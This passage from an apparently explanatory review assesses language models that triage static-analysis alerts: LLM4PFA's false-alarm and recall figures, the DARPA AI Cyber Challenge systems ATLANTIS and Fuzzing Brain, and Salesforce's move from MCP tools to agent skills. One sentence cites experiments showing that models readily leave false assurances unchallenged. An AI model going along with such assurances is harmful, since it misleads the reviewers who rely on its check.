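| DeepSeek R1 | 95 → 311 | 17 → 15 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 171 → **322** | 40 → 22 |
| GPT-4o | 148 → **322** | 36 → 26 |

LLM4PFA improved both numbers for every model. According to the paper's summary, the system removed 94% to 98% of false alarms "with high recall", but it still lost 12% to 25% of the real bugs. Du and colleagues acknowledge that companies expect a recall of at least 90%, which LLM4PFA did not reach with any model. Claude and DeepSeek reached it with a simple prompt to reason step by step, but removed only about a quarter of the false alarms.

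The study also contains a misleading accuracy figure. LineVul, an older neural network, classified every alert as false and so discarded all 105 real bugs. Its accuracy was still 76%, higher than that of any of the 16 combinations of a language model and a prompt without program analysis.

LLM4PFA took 13 to 58 seconds and cost 0.25 to 12 cents per alert. The methods whose costs the researchers measured ranged from 2.1 to 109.5 seconds and from 0.11 to 12 cents. Du and colleagues conclude that a model could replace one of the two rounds of human review.

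The time saved depends on whether people check the alerts that LLM4PFA dismisses. At ten minutes per reading, two rounds of manual review take about 127 hours for the whole dataset. If LLM4PFA with Claude replaced the first round, a reviewer read everything it dismissed and developers read the rest, people would read each alert once. This would take 72 hours, and they could still catch the 13 suppressed bugs. If they read only the 111 alerts that the system kept, they would need less than 19 hours but would miss the 13 bugs.

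The researchers add that a model's explanation cuts reading time from about ten minutes to three, and that even a partly wrong explanation helps. They don't describe how they measured this. A reviewer who reads faster may also check less, and Liu and Gao's experiments showed how easily models, at least, leave a false assurance unchallenged.

The alerts that every method got wrong were in functions 96 lines longer than average, with 21 more conditional statements. Du and colleagues infer that models struggle with both long code and many interacting conditions, but the longer functions in this dataset also have more conditions, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. The researchers also note that most of BkCheck's alerts involve only short pieces of code. Results could be worse for an analyser that reports long paths through many functions.

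### Checking reports against crashes

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Entrants built systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. In the final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours on open-source projects written in C and Java. Their tasks included deciding whether each alert they received in SARIF format was valid.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the competition written partly by members of the Fuzzing Brain team, counts 13 such alerts, eight valid and five invalid. A system that called them all valid would have been right eight times. A correct verdict earned at most one point, while a working patch earned up to six. A team that got half of its submissions on a project wrong lost only about 6% of its points for that project. The contest therefore gave teams little reason to perfect this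 step, and 13 alerts are too few to measure how reliable their methods were.

The methods are more informative because they judge alerts using evidence from running the program. *ATLANTIS* (2025) describes the winning system, which compares each alert with the crashes and patches it has already produced. The developers first used a statistical comparison for this and later replaced it with a model. The model receives the alert, the crash log, any patch and an estimate of whether the program can reach the flagged code. The system confirms an alert only if the model finds a match, so the result still depends on the model's judgement of whether a crash comes from the bug in the alert.

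Fuzzing Brain, which came fourth, relies on fuzzers, programs that feed generated inputs to software until it crashes. According to *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the system extracts the function and line numbers from an alert and uses static analysis to determine whether any fuzzer can reach that function. If none can, three models judge the alert from the source code and the majority decides. If there is no majority, the system postpones the verdict.

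Meanwhile, other parts of the system use the alert as a guide to try to produce a crash. The alert counts as valid if they succeed or if it matches a crash that the system found independently. To check for a match, the software first looks for the reported location in the crash trace and, if necessary, has models compare the descriptions.

For C programs, the reachability check times out after ten minutes and returns an empty result, as if no fuzzer could reach the function. The developers also cut down very large programs before analysing them. The vote offers some protection, since the system doesn't reject an alert on reachability alone.

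Sheng and colleagues are unusually open about what went wrong with Fuzzing Brain. It found 28 vulnerabilities, six of them previously unknown, and patched 14, but it submitted nothing after the fourth day. The team doesn't know why, because the logs were on temporary machines that no longer exist. A missing parameter made the programs that test patches crash silently, so the system submitted many patches without testing them against known crashes. Several processes also sometimes wrote their inputs to the same file, and the system then submitted the wrong file as proof of a vulnerability.

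All of these were faults in the software around the models. Models had written more than 90% of that software, which the team says made it much harder to debug. Even when a pipeline requires a crash as evidence, its reliability depends on the code that records the crash.

### Salesforce's move from MCP tools to skills

Salesforce's Code Analyzer combines several static analysers. According to its *Release Notes*, Salesforce first released MCP tools for Code Analyzer as a preview and later declared them ready for general use. But as of June 2026 it no longer supports MCP and tells users to switch to skills, according to a notice in its *Use MCP Tools to Analyze Your Code*.

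A skill is a folder of written instructions for an agent, often with scripts. According to Salesforce's *Headless Development with Skills and a Claude Code Plugin* (2026), the agent at first sees only the skill's name and description and loads the rest when needed. In Salesforce's example, the agent uses the new skill to turn the request "find duplicate code in my project" into an ordinary command.

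The notice gives no reason for the change. It advises people to run the analyser without a model where possible, because using a model costs money and has an environmental impact, but that applies to skills as well. The skill's instruction file, reproduced in Kortix's *dx code analyzer run*, comes closest to giving a reason when it forbids the agent to use MCP tools because they "bypass the script workflow".

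In this workflow, the agent saves the results to a file and runs fixed scripts to count, filter and sort them. It is not allowed to open the file or write its own code to search it. The file can be larger than 10 megabytes, which is 2.5 million tokens at four characters per token.

Saving tokens is a plausible motive for Salesforce's move from its old tools to a skill. *Why We Deleted Most of Our MCP Tools*, by the build-tool company Nx, gives this reason for a similar move. But Salesforce's old tool for reading results already returned only ten by default, and the old tools had other limits that may have mattered more. One scan could cover at most ten files and could not use the Graph Engine, the part of Code Analyzer that follows data through a program. The skill can scan a whole project with every engine.

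The two companies also disagree about how an agent should read results. Nx trusts the agent to extract what it needs with general tools such as `jq`, a program for searching JSON. Salesforce's instructions forbid `jq` because agents tend to get the quotation marks wrong. The tests of JSON Processor compared model-written code with direct reading, not with fixed scripts, so they don't show which company's approach works better.

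Even with skills, an empty report can be misleading. According to the instruction file, a guessed rule name returns no results, so the agent should look the name up first, but whether it does so depends on the model. The Graph Engine can also miss problems because it has a time limit for each entry point into the program. Salesforce lowered this limit from 15 minutes to 30 seconds, and according to the release notes, the engine may now miss violations in complex code.

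Salesforce still uses MCP elsewhere. Its plugin for Claude Code, announced in August 2026, combines about 40 skills with three MCP servers. In July, Salesforce (2026) described MCP+, in which a cheaper model extracts the relevant part of a tool's output before the agent sees it. This response wrapper relies on a model, whereas the Code Analyzer skill uses fixed scripts.

According to the August announcement, individual skills originally had no version numbers, and updates sometimes changed how an agent worked without notice in the documentation. Salesforce has since added version numbers and automatic checks before release. It has published no comparison of how many defects agents miss with the skills and with the old MCP tools.
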